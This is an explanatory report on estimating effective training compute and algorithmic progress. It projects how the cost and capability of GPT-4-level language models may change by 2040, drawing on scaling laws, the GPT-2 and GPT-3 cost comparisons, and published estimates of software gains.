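# Projecting Effective Training-Compute Gains to 2040 for GPT-4-Level AI

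## What effective compute is, and why GPT-4 serves as the yardstick

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Training one takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, but the amount needed for a given level of ability keeps falling as researchers improve their algorithms and data. Chips also improve, so each unit of arithmetic costs less. Effective compute measures the combined effect of better methods and more arithmetic on a single scale. Projecting it to 2040 requires a fixed reference point. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a good choice because other developers have since matched it and there is a usable estimate of how much arithmetic its training took.

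### Training and how to count it

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they give it a large body of text, split into tokens (words or fragments of words), and have it predict each next token. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. The pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the model's average prediction error on text outside the training set, so lower is better. In post-training, developers turn this text predictor into a usable assistant by training it further on example answers, often adding reinforcement learning, which makes good outputs more frequent by rewarding them.

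The unit of account is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a run. For each token, computing the guess takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Hence the standard rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

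*Estimation*, a guide to the model database of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, uses this rule wherever a developer discloses enough information. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, took 3.8×10^25 FLOP to train, which by the rule corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens. Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the rule counts only those active parameters. Epoch AI notes that, by convention, training compute covers only the final training run, not the experiments that led up to it. A developer's total research compute is therefore larger than the training figure.

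Pretraining has usually accounted for most of the total compute. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 235,000 hours of pretraining on Nvidia A100 chips and about 4,000 of post-training for an open language model. That ratio may not hold for the newest reasoning models, which rely much more on post-training and whose developers seldom publish how much compute it takes. Pretraining loss still seems to affect the finished model's ability. In the experiments of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), models with lower pretraining loss consistently scored higher after reinforcement learning. Those runs used between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP of reinforcement learning, far below GPT-4's scale, so they support using loss as a proxy for ability but don't settle the question.

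### Scaling curves and effective compute

Loss falls with compute in a regular way. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the usual form of this scaling law:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is training compute, L is the final loss, and a, b and c are constants fitted to smaller runs. The exponent b is negative, so loss declines as compute grows, but never below c, the loss from the part of the text that no amount of training makes predictable. OpenAI fitted the curve to runs with as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately.

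Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so people in the field think in factors of ten, or orders of magnitude (OOMs). If b were −0.05, for example, ten times the compute would cut the loss above c by only 11%, and halving it would take about a million times the compute.

With ability plotted on the vertical axis and compute on the horizontal, a better algorithm or a cleaner dataset moves the curve to the left, because each level of ability takes less compute to reach. The software gain is the size of that shift, expressed as a factor. Researchers often call this gain algorithmic progress, although Epoch AI points out that much of it may come from better data.

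Effective compute is the actual compute used in a training run multiplied by the software gain since a reference date. If a developer in 2023 needs 2×10^25 FLOP to reach a given level of capability and a later developer needs only 5×10^24, the software gain is 4. If the later developer spends the full 2×10^25 FLOP, the run's effective compute is 8×10^25 FLOP, because the 2023 methods would have needed that much to match its result.

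The idea of effective compute goes back to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), in which Hernandez and Brown asked how much compute it would have taken to scale up the models of 2012 until they matched those of 2018. Their definition of scaling up allows more compute, parameters and data, and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold over the period, and they measured a 25-fold software gain on an image-recognition task. They multiplied the two and estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold.

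Multiplying like this assumes that the whole curve shifts left by the same factor, which it may not. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that some gains are scale-dependent, saving a larger share of compute in large runs than in small ones, and that the measured gain depends heavily on the reference chosen. A claim that software has improved a hundredfold is therefore incomplete without a scale and a reference, and stating every figure relative to GPT-4 provides both.

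### Converting between rates

Researchers report software gains in three interchangeable ways. The first is the factor g by which the compute requirement falls each year. The second is orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year, which is log₁₀ g. The third is the halving time, the number of months the requirement takes to fall by half, which is 12 × log₁₀ 2 / log₁₀ g, or about 3.6 divided by the OOMs per year. A factor of 3 a year is thus 0.48 OOMs a year, or a halving about every 7.6 months.

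| Yearly factor | OOMs per year | Halving time (months) | Years to gain 3 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.18 | 20.5 | 17.0 |
| 2× | 0.30 | 12.0 | 10.0 |
| 3× | 0.48 | 7.6 | 6.3 |
| 5× | 0.70 | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| 10× | 1.00 | 3.6 | 3.0 |

A halving time can also be converted to an annual gain. Epoch AI reports that the compute needed for a given language-modelling performance halved roughly every 8 months, which is a gain of about 2.8×, or 0.45 OOM, a year.

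OOMs are the most convenient unit for long projections because successive gains can be added instead of multiplied. They also make it easy to see how much a projection depends on the assumed growth rate. GPT-4 was released about 17 years before 2040, so two projections whose rates differ by 0.1 OOM a year will end up about 1.7 OOMs apart, a factor of about 50.

### How much compute GPT-4 took

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute. It cited competition and safety as its reasons for leaving that figure out of its GPT-4 report, along with the model's size and hardware. The commonly used figure of about 2×10^25 FLOP comes from Epoch AI, which estimates 2.1×10^25 from the chips OpenAI reportedly used and how long they ran.

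Working from Epoch AI's data, *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) puts GPT-4's training run at 57 million A100-hours. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives the duration as 90 to 100 days, so about 25,000 chips must have run around the clock. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second, and at that speed 57 million hours would yield 6.4×10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50% of the maximum as typical for large runs, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At those rates, the run would have used between 1.9 and 3.2×10^25 FLOP, and the listed figure implies a rate of 33%.

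The estimate of GPT-4's training compute relies on secondhand reports about the hardware, and Epoch AI's guide uses GPT-4 as its example of a "Speculative" entry. The guide's 90% interval for that grade extends a factor of 31 in each direction, which would put GPT-4 between 7×10^23 and 6.5×10^26 FLOP.

That is surely too wide. Figures from another company, Inflection, allow a rough check. Inflection disclosed that Inflection-2 took 1.0×10^25 FLOP and later said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute. If the later, stronger model took at least as much compute as its predecessor, as Epoch AI assumes, GPT-4 took at least 2.5×10^25 FLOP. The assumption could be wrong, but the result is close enough to the hardware estimate that an error of a factor of two is more believable than one of thirty.

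An error of that size has a limited effect on a projection. It shifts every absolute figure by 0.3 OOM, which is less than eight months of progress at 3× a year. The software gain is a ratio, so it does not change.

GPT-4 has also become a common unit for measuring training runs. Epoch AI uses multiples of GPT-4 to describe the size of runs that might be possible in 2030, and Lee calculated in December 2025 that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data centre could complete 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month.

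*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, on which the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The same analysis found signs that some developers' models are stronger at code and others at images, so two models that score 1.60 may be good at different things. "GPT-4 level" is a range of roughly equal overall ability, and defining it by pretraining loss may give a different answer from defining it by test scores.

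### Two questions about 2040

Projections from this yardstick can hold either ability or compute constant. The cost question is what it will cost in 2040 to train a model at GPT-4 level, and the capability question is how capable a model trained that year with 2×10^25 FLOP will be.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, draw the same distinction for a fixed budget in dollars. Their "access effect" is the fall in the cost of reaching a given performance, which lets more developers reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Their "performance effect" is the rise in the performance a given budget can achieve. On the graph, the access effect is the horizontal distance between the old curve and the new one, and the performance effect is the vertical distance.

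Because the curve is flat, a large increase in effective compute can produce only a modest gain in capability. Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that ten times the effective compute adds between 0.3 and 0.5 units on their capability scale, a quarter to a half of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A tenfold software gain therefore cuts the compute needed to reach GPT-4 level by 90%, but in a training run the size of GPT-4's, it adds at most about half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

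The cost question is also safer to answer, because AI has already reached GPT-4's level and we only need to estimate how cheaply people can reproduce it. The capability question requires extending the curve beyond the capabilities of any model that existed in 2023.

### Catch-up and frontier progress

Published rates of software progress disagree partly because they measure different things. Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the least compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Analysts can observe it fairly directly by finding later models that reach the same score and checking how much compute each one took. Frontier progress is the software gain available to a developer who is pushing beyond what any model has done. It is much harder to measure because the comparison would require scaling up the old methods until they equal the newest model, which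 nobody has a reason to do. Researchers have to extrapolate from scaling laws instead.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps developers catch up to the frontier but not advance it. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. The usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, so the saving looks like a pure software gain. But if the largest existing models took 10^25 FLOP to train, distillation can only reproduce them with less compute, not make a new 10^25 FLOP run better than all of them.

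The two can differ widely. According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), the compute needed for modest levels of capability fell by factors of up to 8,000 over the period studied, while algorithmic advances shared by all developers accounted for a factor of 7.5. Most of the improvement at the frontier came from growth in compute. The 8,000 figure is an upper extreme and includes improvements specific to single developers and models, so it does not represent the normal pace of catch-up.

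Catch-up is not necessarily the faster of the two. Hernandez and Brown point out that catch-up can be measured only once a capability exists, and the largest savings may come before that. They estimate that scaling up an early game-playing system to match AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, might have taken at least 1,000 times AlphaGo's compute, a gain that measurements of catch-up would not include.

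Catch-up progress is the right measure for the cost question, because everyone who has trained a model to GPT-4 level since March 2023 has had stronger models to learn from and proof that the goal is attainable. The capability question is how far better methods can take a fixed amount of compute without a more able model to copy, so it depends mainly on frontier progress. In 2040, however, a run of 2×10^25 FLOP will almost certainly be small, and its developer may well have far larger models to distil from. If so, a projection based on frontier progress alone will understate what the run can produce. A projection that uses the catch-up rate will instead credit the run with compute that someone else used to train those larger models.

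## Separating software gains, hardware gains and spending

The dollar cost of training depends on the price of a FLOP as well as on catch-up progress. A projection has to combine the two trends without counting the same improvement twice.

### The cost formula

For a fixed level of capability:

cost in dollars = starting FLOP ÷ software gain ÷ FLOP per dollar

Pilz and colleagues describe the same relation as two steps, in which hardware converts money into compute and algorithms then convert compute into performance. The formula assumes that neither the price of a FLOP nor the software gain depends on the size of the run.

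FLOP per dollar depends on a chip's peak speed, the share of that speed a training run achieves (its utilisation) and the rental price:

FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600 ÷ hourly price

Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A developer who rents H100s at $3 an hour and achieves 40% utilisation gets about 4.7×10^17 FLOP per dollar, and would pay about $42 million for GPT-4's 2×10^25 FLOP. A tenfold software gain would cut the cost of reaching GPT-4 level to $4.2 million. If FLOP per dollar then doubled, the cost would fall to $2.1 million.

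Software and hardware gains each divide the training cost, so the gains multiply and their OOMs add. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would have become 11 times as efficient over the same years. Together, these gains would cut the cost 484-fold, or by 1.64 + 1.04 = 2.68 OOMs.

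Software's share of a fall in training cost can't be worked out from the dollar figures alone. In the DAWNBench contest, the cost of training an image classifier to about 93% accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, in less than a year. Hernandez and Brown found that the FLOP needed for that accuracy halved only every 17 months, a pace that would have saved about 40% in a year. Most of the fall in cost probably came from the other factors they list: better chips, cheaper cloud computing and higher utilisation.

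The formula excludes growth in budgets. A developer who buys ten times as many chips gets ten times the compute for ten times the money, so the cost of a given capability stays the same. Larger budgets do change who can afford that capability and how far the largest developers can push the frontier. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* estimates that spending on compute for final training runs grew by 0.49 OOM a year between 2009 and 2022, roughly tripling every year. Frontier models therefore became more expensive even as the cost of reaching any past level of capability fell. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, explains in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that the two go together because companies put their savings straight into training smarter models.

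Spending affects software and hardware gains indirectly, by paying for the research that produces them. But past rates of progress already reflect past research budgets, so also multiplying a projection by budget growth would count that effect twice.

### Counting one gain twice

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) gives two examples of how double counting can happen. In one, a developer is training at 60% utilisation and buys more chips. The chips now spend longer waiting for data from each other, and utilisation drops to 40%. Engineers then rewrite the code and bring utilisation back to 60%. This makes training 1.5 times as fast, and the company may record a 1.5-fold software gain.

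Suppose the cluster doubled in size and delivered twice as many FLOP for twice the money. Effective compute would double, but FLOP per dollar would be back at its original value, so nothing in the cost formula would change. Multiplying the doubling of compute by a software gain of 1.5 would wrongly show that effective compute had tripled.

Published figures suggest that much of the engineering work on utilisation is of this kind. A commenter on Byrnes's essay lists utilisation of 30% in 2019 for a run on a single chip, 46% in 2022 for Google's PaLM, and 39% in 2025 for Meta's Llama 4, which used 32,000 chips. Utilisation also cannot exceed 100%, so a developer at 40% can gain at most a factor of 2.5, or 0.4 OOM, in total.

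Byrnes's other example concerns precision. Chips can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so a chip designer may add fast 8-bit arithmetic. Training with 8-bit numbers works only if researchers also find ways to keep rounding errors from spoiling the result. If the cost of training falls by a factor of 1.3, the chip designers and the researchers can both fairly claim the credit, and a projection may count the gain as both hardware and software progress. The gain can be much larger than 1.3, since Pilz and colleagues report that specialisation, including lower-precision formats, has raised the price performance of chips by up to a factor of ten.

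Lower precision counts as a hardware gain. An 8-bit multiplication is one FLOP, just as a 16-bit one is, so lower precision raises the number of FLOP a dollar buys without reducing the number a model needs. If rounding errors mean that the model needs more training steps, the extra FLOP count against the software gain. Hernandez and Brown in effect followed this rule, since their 44-fold figure leaves out savings from both lower precision and higher utilisation.

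### Amodei's figure of 4× a year

Amodei guesses that the curve relating training cost to capability now shifts by about 4× a year. He starts from Hernandez and Brown's result, equivalent to 1.68× a year, and says that progress has probably sped up since and that their number leaves out hardware and efficiency.

Byrnes objects that 4× a year is far too fast for algorithms. Most large language models use a design from 2017 called the Transformer, and seven years at 4× would mean a gain of about 16,000×. When commenters pointed out that Amodei was giving the current rate and that it could have been lower in the past, Byrnes replied that Amodei must still believe in a gain of at least 3,000×. Amodei writes that companies find a 10× improvement "every once in a while", and three of those alone would multiply to 1,000×. Byrnes can find less than a 10× gain since 2018 from improvements to the learning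 algorithm, not counting the Transformer itself. He suspects that Amodei's figure includes better data, methods for handling longer texts and a good deal of double counting.

Amodei's wording supports a simpler explanation, that his 4× a year already combines software and hardware gains. He writes that new generations of hardware have "the same effect" as better algorithms, and later calls 4× a year the historical trend in the cost curve. On that reading, someone would double count hardware progress only by multiplying the 4× by it again. If FLOP per dollar grows by 30% a year, the Epoch AI figure that Byrnes uses, the software part is about 3.1×.

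The size of the gap also depends on how quickly progress sped up. If the combined rate rose steadily from 2.2× a year (1.68 for software times 1.3 for hardware) to 4× over seven years, the total gain would be about 2,000×, made up of 6× from hardware multiplied by about 300× from software. Byrnes's factor of 10 for learning algorithms is well short of 300. But in his account of GPT-2, below, better data and better use of chips contribute another factor of 20, which would bring the total to 200, so much of the disagreement is about which improvements to call algorithmic.

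There is little independent evidence to settle the rest. Epoch AI's opinion piece *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats other estimates as corroborating Amodei. It gives a guess of 10× a year for software alone, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, but calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Amodei has seen Anthropic's internal results, whereas Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models. However, outsiders can't check what Anthropic counts.

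Treating 4× as a combined gain is the safe choice for a projection. Multiplying it by a further 1.3× a year for hardware would inflate the result by a factor of about 86 over 17 years, or nearly 2 OOMs.

### GPT-2 for $73

The best-documented fall in the cost of a fixed capability concerns GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI trained in 2019. Andrej Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, works out the original cost from the hardware and the rental price at the time:

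32 chips × 168 hours × $8 an hour ≈ $43,000

Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has written a small training program called nanochat. In January 2026 it produced a model that slightly outscored GPT-2 on CORE, a combination of 22 tests, using eight H100s:

8 chips × 3.04 hours × $3 an hour ≈ $73

The cost fell by a factor of about 600, or 2.8 OOMs, in seven years. That is 0.4 OOM a year, a factor of 2.5. Byrnes suggests how the total might break down:

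| Source of the gain | Factor | OOMs | Place in the cost formula | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 0.78 | FLOP per dollar | General trend of 30% a year |
| Optimisation (using chips better) | 2.5 | 0.40 | FLOP per dollar | Guess |
| Learning algorithm | 5 | 0.70 | Software gain | Judgement, informed by experiments |
| Better data | 8 | 0.90 | Software gain | Guess |
| Total | 600 | 2.78 | Combined gain | A real run against 2019 prices |

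Under the cost formula, FLOP per dollar rose 15-fold and the software gain was 40-fold. Only the total comes from a direct comparison. Byrnes chose the breakdown to show that his general view could account for the total, and says he didn't check the individual figures in detail.

nanochat's *Leaderboard* records that the January run used 4.33×10^19 FLOP in 10,949 seconds, which is 50% of the peak throughput of eight H100s. For optimisation to have contributed a factor of 2.5, the 2019 run must have achieved only 20% of its hardware's peak. Utilisation in GPT-3's training a year later was about that low. But GPT-2 was trained on Google's TPUs, and another commenter on Byrnes's essay notes that these tend to reach higher utilisation than Nvidia's chips. Karpathy gives no FLOP count for the original run, so its utilisation remains uncertain.

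The factor of 5 for the learning algorithm draws on work by Gundlach and colleagues, who tested innovations from 2012 to 2023 and could account for less than a tenfold gain at small scale. The factor of 8 for data is plausible because CORE tests knowledge and reasoning, and nanochat was trained on text filtered for educational value, whereas GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

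Experiments in *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) give similar figures for 2019 to 2025, with gains of 12× from data and 3.7× from model design, which multiply to 44×. But changing both together gave only 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. Gains can overlap even within software, so multiplying factors from separate tests can overstate the total. If the software gain for GPT-2 was also nearer 15× than 40×, FLOP per dollar must have risen 40-fold to make up the difference.

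Karpathy's own runs avoid part of this problem because he kept using the same kind of machine. In July 2024 he reproduced GPT-2 on eight H100s in 24 hours for $672, according to Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024). The January 2026 run was about eight times as fast, and none of that speedup can have come from newer chips. The 2024 evaluation was less thorough, so the two models may not be exactly equal.

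Later changes to nanochat show how much individual improvements contribute. A new dataset cut training time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, and changes found by an autonomous AI system then cut it to 1.80. Switching most of the model to 8-bit arithmetic, along with making the model slightly larger, saved only 4%, although an H100 can do 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The switch would have appeared as a doubling in a hardware trend based on peak 8-bit speed. By mid-March the record was 1.65 hours, according to RepoPilot. At $24 an hour for the machine, that is about $40, less than a thousandth of the 2019 cost.

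### GPT-3 with 170 times less compute

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 using 3.14×10^23 FLOP on 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips over 14.8 days. In early 2024, an outside analyst's central estimates were that OpenAI could by then train an equally capable model with 170 times fewer FLOP and 414 times less hardware.

The larger number, 414, measures the reduction in chip-hours, adjusted for peak speed so that one hour on an H100 counts as 7.9 hours on a V100. It therefore excludes the benefit of faster chips and any change in rental prices. It combines the software gain of 170 with a further factor of 2.4 from higher utilisation and lower precision. The fall in dollar cost would be 414 multiplied by the growth in peak FLOP per dollar at a fixed precision. Using a hardware trend that already included the move to lower precision would count part of the 2.4 twice.

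The analyst set a range for each of six improvements, drew random values from the ranges and multiplied them, but nobody trained a model to test these numbers. Some ranges had good support. For example, GPT-3 had too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on, and according to scaling laws, a model with 30 billion parameters trained on 610 billion tokens would match it with about a third of the compute. The range for OpenAI's unpublished methods, from 1.5 to 13, was little more than a guess. The analyst also found it suspicious that the middle estimates for all six improvements were so similar, between 2.2 and 3.5.

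A gain of 170 over four years is 3.6× a year, while Byrnes's software gain of 40 for GPT-2 is 1.7× a year. Some of the difference may come from gains that depend on scale, since GPT-3's training run was far larger. If these rates continued for 17 years after GPT-4, the slower one would give 3.9 OOMs and the faster one 9.5. A gain of 9.5 OOMs would let a developer train a GPT-4-level model in about seven seconds on a single H100. The faster rate can't hold for that long, in part because it includes corrections that developers can make only once, such as fixing the balance between parameters and text.

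## Estimating past software gains from published models

The GPT-2 and GPT-3 comparisons each follow a single model. To estimate a general rate, researchers use data on the release dates, training compute and performance of many models. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by 3× to 60× a year. Over 17 years, 3× a year comes to about 8 OOMs and 60× to about 30. The higher rate can't last that long, because GPT-4 took 2×10^25 FLOP and at 60× a year the requirement would fall below one FLOP in 2037.

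Some researchers fit an equation that relates performance to compute and release date. Others track the model that reaches each level of capability with the least compute, which usually gives higher rates of software progress.

### Fitting an equation to pretraining loss

Hernandez and Brown retrained image classifiers until each matched AlexNet, and found that the compute required fell 44-fold over seven years, or 1.7× a year. The result of such a comparison depends heavily on the target. Early designs can reach an easy target with a little extra compute, which makes software progress look small, but they might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard one. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, the choice of target can change the estimated pace by about a factor of ten. In 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu avoided choosing a target by fitting one equation to many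 image classifiers at once, and found that the compute requirement halved every nine months, or 2.5× a year.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, did the same for language models. They started from a standard scaling law:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss on test text, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no amount of training removes. The other two terms are the errors that come from having a limited model and limited text, and α and β set how quickly those errors shrink as the model and the dataset grow. Ho and colleagues then replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow over time:

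effective N = N × e^(n × years)
effective D = D × e^(d × years)

A model trained later therefore performs as if it had more parameters and had been trained on more text. Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows by a factor of e^(n + d) a year. For example, if n were 0.3 and d were 0.7, the software gain would be e^1, or about 2.7× a year.

The data covered 231 models from 2012 to 2023, spanning eight OOMs of training compute. The researchers measured performance as loss on standard text collections, two from Wikipedia plus the older Penn Treebank. They tried about 90 versions of the equation, testing each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a software gain of 2.7× a year, with a range of 1.8× to 6.3×.

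This range assumes the preferred equation is correct. When Ho and colleagues pooled the ten versions of the equation that predicted best, the central estimate barely moved, to 7.8 months, but the interval widened to 1.5–17.6 months, or 1.6× to 256× a year. Epoch AI reports a later recalculation with updated data that puts the range at 1.5× to 64× a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2–6× a year, citing a 2024 study. That range matches the original interval, so it probably understates the uncertainty.

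The interval is so wide partly because newer models tended to use both better software and more compute, which makes their effects on loss hard to separate when fitting the equation. The fitted trend also implies that better methods between 2014 and 2023 were equivalent to using about 22,000 times as much compute, but no pair of models in the data shows a gain of even 10,000×, since nobody in 2014 trained a language model with a huge amount of compute. The long-run total is therefore an extrapolation even for the past.

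### Fitting an equation to test scores

Pretraining loss leaves out everything that post-training adds. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues instead used their capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60, and a simpler equation:

C = k × ln F + b

C is capability and F is training compute. The slope k is the capability gained from a given proportional increase in compute, and b represents the quality of the software.

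They first estimated k from families of models that a developer had trained in several sizes with the same methods and data. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. They then used this value to calculate b for the most capable models of each period, leaving out those they believed to be distilled, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168) each year, so the software gain is about 6× a year.

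The result is very sensitive to k, which is in the denominator of an exponent. The Llama 2 models have a k of 0.20, which gives 4× a year, while the Llama 3.1 models have a k of 0.12, which gives 20×. Statistical error within each family widens the range to between 1× and 50×. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to drop it.

They also estimated k from every model with a compute estimate, which gave a software gain of 2.7× a year. That method overstates the effect of compute, because models with more compute also tend to have better software. Fitting k and the yearly gain in one regression gave 20×, with an interval of 7× to 40×. Estimates from nearly the same data can therefore range from 2.7× to 20× a year, depending on how an analyst separates the effect of compute from the effect of time.

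### Following the cheapest model

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took a more direct approach. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used tests, for models released between March 2023 and September 2025.

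Scher set thresholds on the index from 5 to 65, in steps of 5. For each threshold, he listed the models that reached it by release date and kept only those that used less compute than every earlier model on the list. He then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The slope of the line is the yearly software gain at that level of capability.

The median of these slopes is 1.21 OOMs a year, or 16×. Scher's weighted average, which gives more weight to the levels he trusted more, is 1.76 OOMs, or 57×, which he rounds to 60×. The average is higher mainly because of the models that score at least 45, which show a fall of 30,000× a year in a series that covers less than seven months. Without that level, the weighted average would be about 25×.

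That series starts with xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute. The two companies had been working separately and xAI had used far more compute to get there, so the difference doesn't show a tenfold improvement in software in a week. Ho and colleagues give a similar example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used a fifth of the compute. Taken literally as a month of software progress, that would be a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million times, a year.

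They tried the same method on their own capability scale, grouping models into bands 0.3 units wide. The estimated rates ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. They consider these estimates less reliable than their main result and put them in an appendix.

The result also depends on which developers' models are included. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* tracks the least compute used to reach a score of 15%, adjusted for guessing, on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Among major developers, that compute fell 50-fold between January 2023 and, at the latest, March 2025, or about 6× a year over the whole period. With small developers included, it fell 8,000-fold, or about 60× a year.

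### The fall in compute at GPT-4's level

GPT-4 scores 21.5 on the index that Scher used, and four of the series start with it in March 2023. Those four come closest to a direct measurement for GPT-4-level AI, the standard this report uses.

| Minimum index score | Models that reached it | Models in the fitted line | Date of the last one | Fall per year | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
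| 5 | 80 | 7 | August 2025 | 16× | 1.20 |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | April 2024 | 70× | 1.85 |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | July 2025 | 11× | 1.04 |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | July 2025 | 8.6× | 0.93 |

The best threshold to use is 20. GPT-4 was far better than it needed to be to score 5 or 10, so its compute overstates what those scores required in 2023. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an earlier and weaker OpenAI model, had already scored 8.3, but Scher had no compute estimate for it. The series for 5 and 10 therefore start too high and fall too steeply. The series for 10 also includes only three models.

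At 8.6× a year, the compute needed for GPT-4's score fell about 150-fold in 28 months, from 2.1×10^25 to about 1.4×10^23 FLOP. The last model in the series appears to be EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, a 1.2-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company LG. By the standard rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training it on 10 to 15 trillion tokens would take about 0.7 to 1.1×10^23 FLOP, 200 to 300 times less than GPT-4 took.

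EXAONE used the least training compute of the models that match GPT-4 in these published series, although models that used less have probably appeared since. As of late November 2026, the newest estimate of the yearly rate in Epoch AI's running list, *AI software progress*, was from February 2026. If the compute requirement had kept falling by a factor of 8.6 a year, matching GPT-4's score in December 2026 would take roughly 7×10^21 FLOP, but that is only an extrapolation.

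The 8.6× rate is uncertain because it depends on which of the eight models are included. When Scher refitted the line with one model removed at a time, the rate ranged from 7.8× to 33×. When he kept only the models with the most reliable compute estimates, GPT-4 was excluded, and the remaining series, which began in July 2024, fell by 40× a year.

Ho and colleagues' capability scale gives similar support, with similar problems. In the band from 1.4 to 1.7, which includes GPT-4, the compute requirement fell by about 10× a year, but moving the band down by just 0.1 raises the rate to 300×. Both analyses put the fall at GPT-4's level near 10× a year, which is encouraging, but both use Epoch AI's compute estimates and share any errors in them.

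A model that matches GPT-4's index score may not match GPT-4 overall. The index heavily weights recent tests, including ones that require using software tools over many steps, which few developers trained for in early 2023. A model with 1.2 billion parameters can make up for limited factual knowledge by doing well at mathematics and code. Matching all of GPT-4's abilities would probably take more compute, so a 150-fold fall may overstate progress towards a true replacement.

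### Differences between developers

The equation in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* assumes that every developer has equally good software at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this is hard to believe and could bias the result, because developers know something about the quality of their methods before they decide how much text and compute to use.

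Suppose the developers with the best methods also train on the most text. Their models do well for both reasons, but the equation includes the amount of text and not the quality of the methods, so it overestimates the effect of text and underestimates software progress. Now suppose a developer with excellent methods chooses to train on little text, while a rival makes up for poor methods with an enormous dataset. The extra text will seem to help very little, so the equation will attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time and overestimate software progress.

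Some evidence suggests an overestimate. Experiments that hold the software fixed put β, which measures how much additional text helps, at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04 from their records. The yearly gain from better use of data is calculated by dividing by β, so Whitfill suggests, as a first pass, that the growth rate could be nine times too high.

The factor of nine applies to the logarithm of the gain. Applied to the whole estimate, it would cut the annual gain from 0.43 OOM (2.7×) to about 0.05 OOM (1.12×), and the total over 17 years from 7.3 OOMs to 0.8.

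A rate as low as 1.12× a year is hard to reconcile with the GPT-2 reproductions. It implies that software improved by a factor of only 2.2 between 2019 and 2026, whereas even the cautious reading of those results gives a factor of about 15. Whitfill also warns that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the models in their data. In Whitfill's simulations, a true growth rate of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% or as 93%, depending on how developers' choices were related to the quality of their methods.

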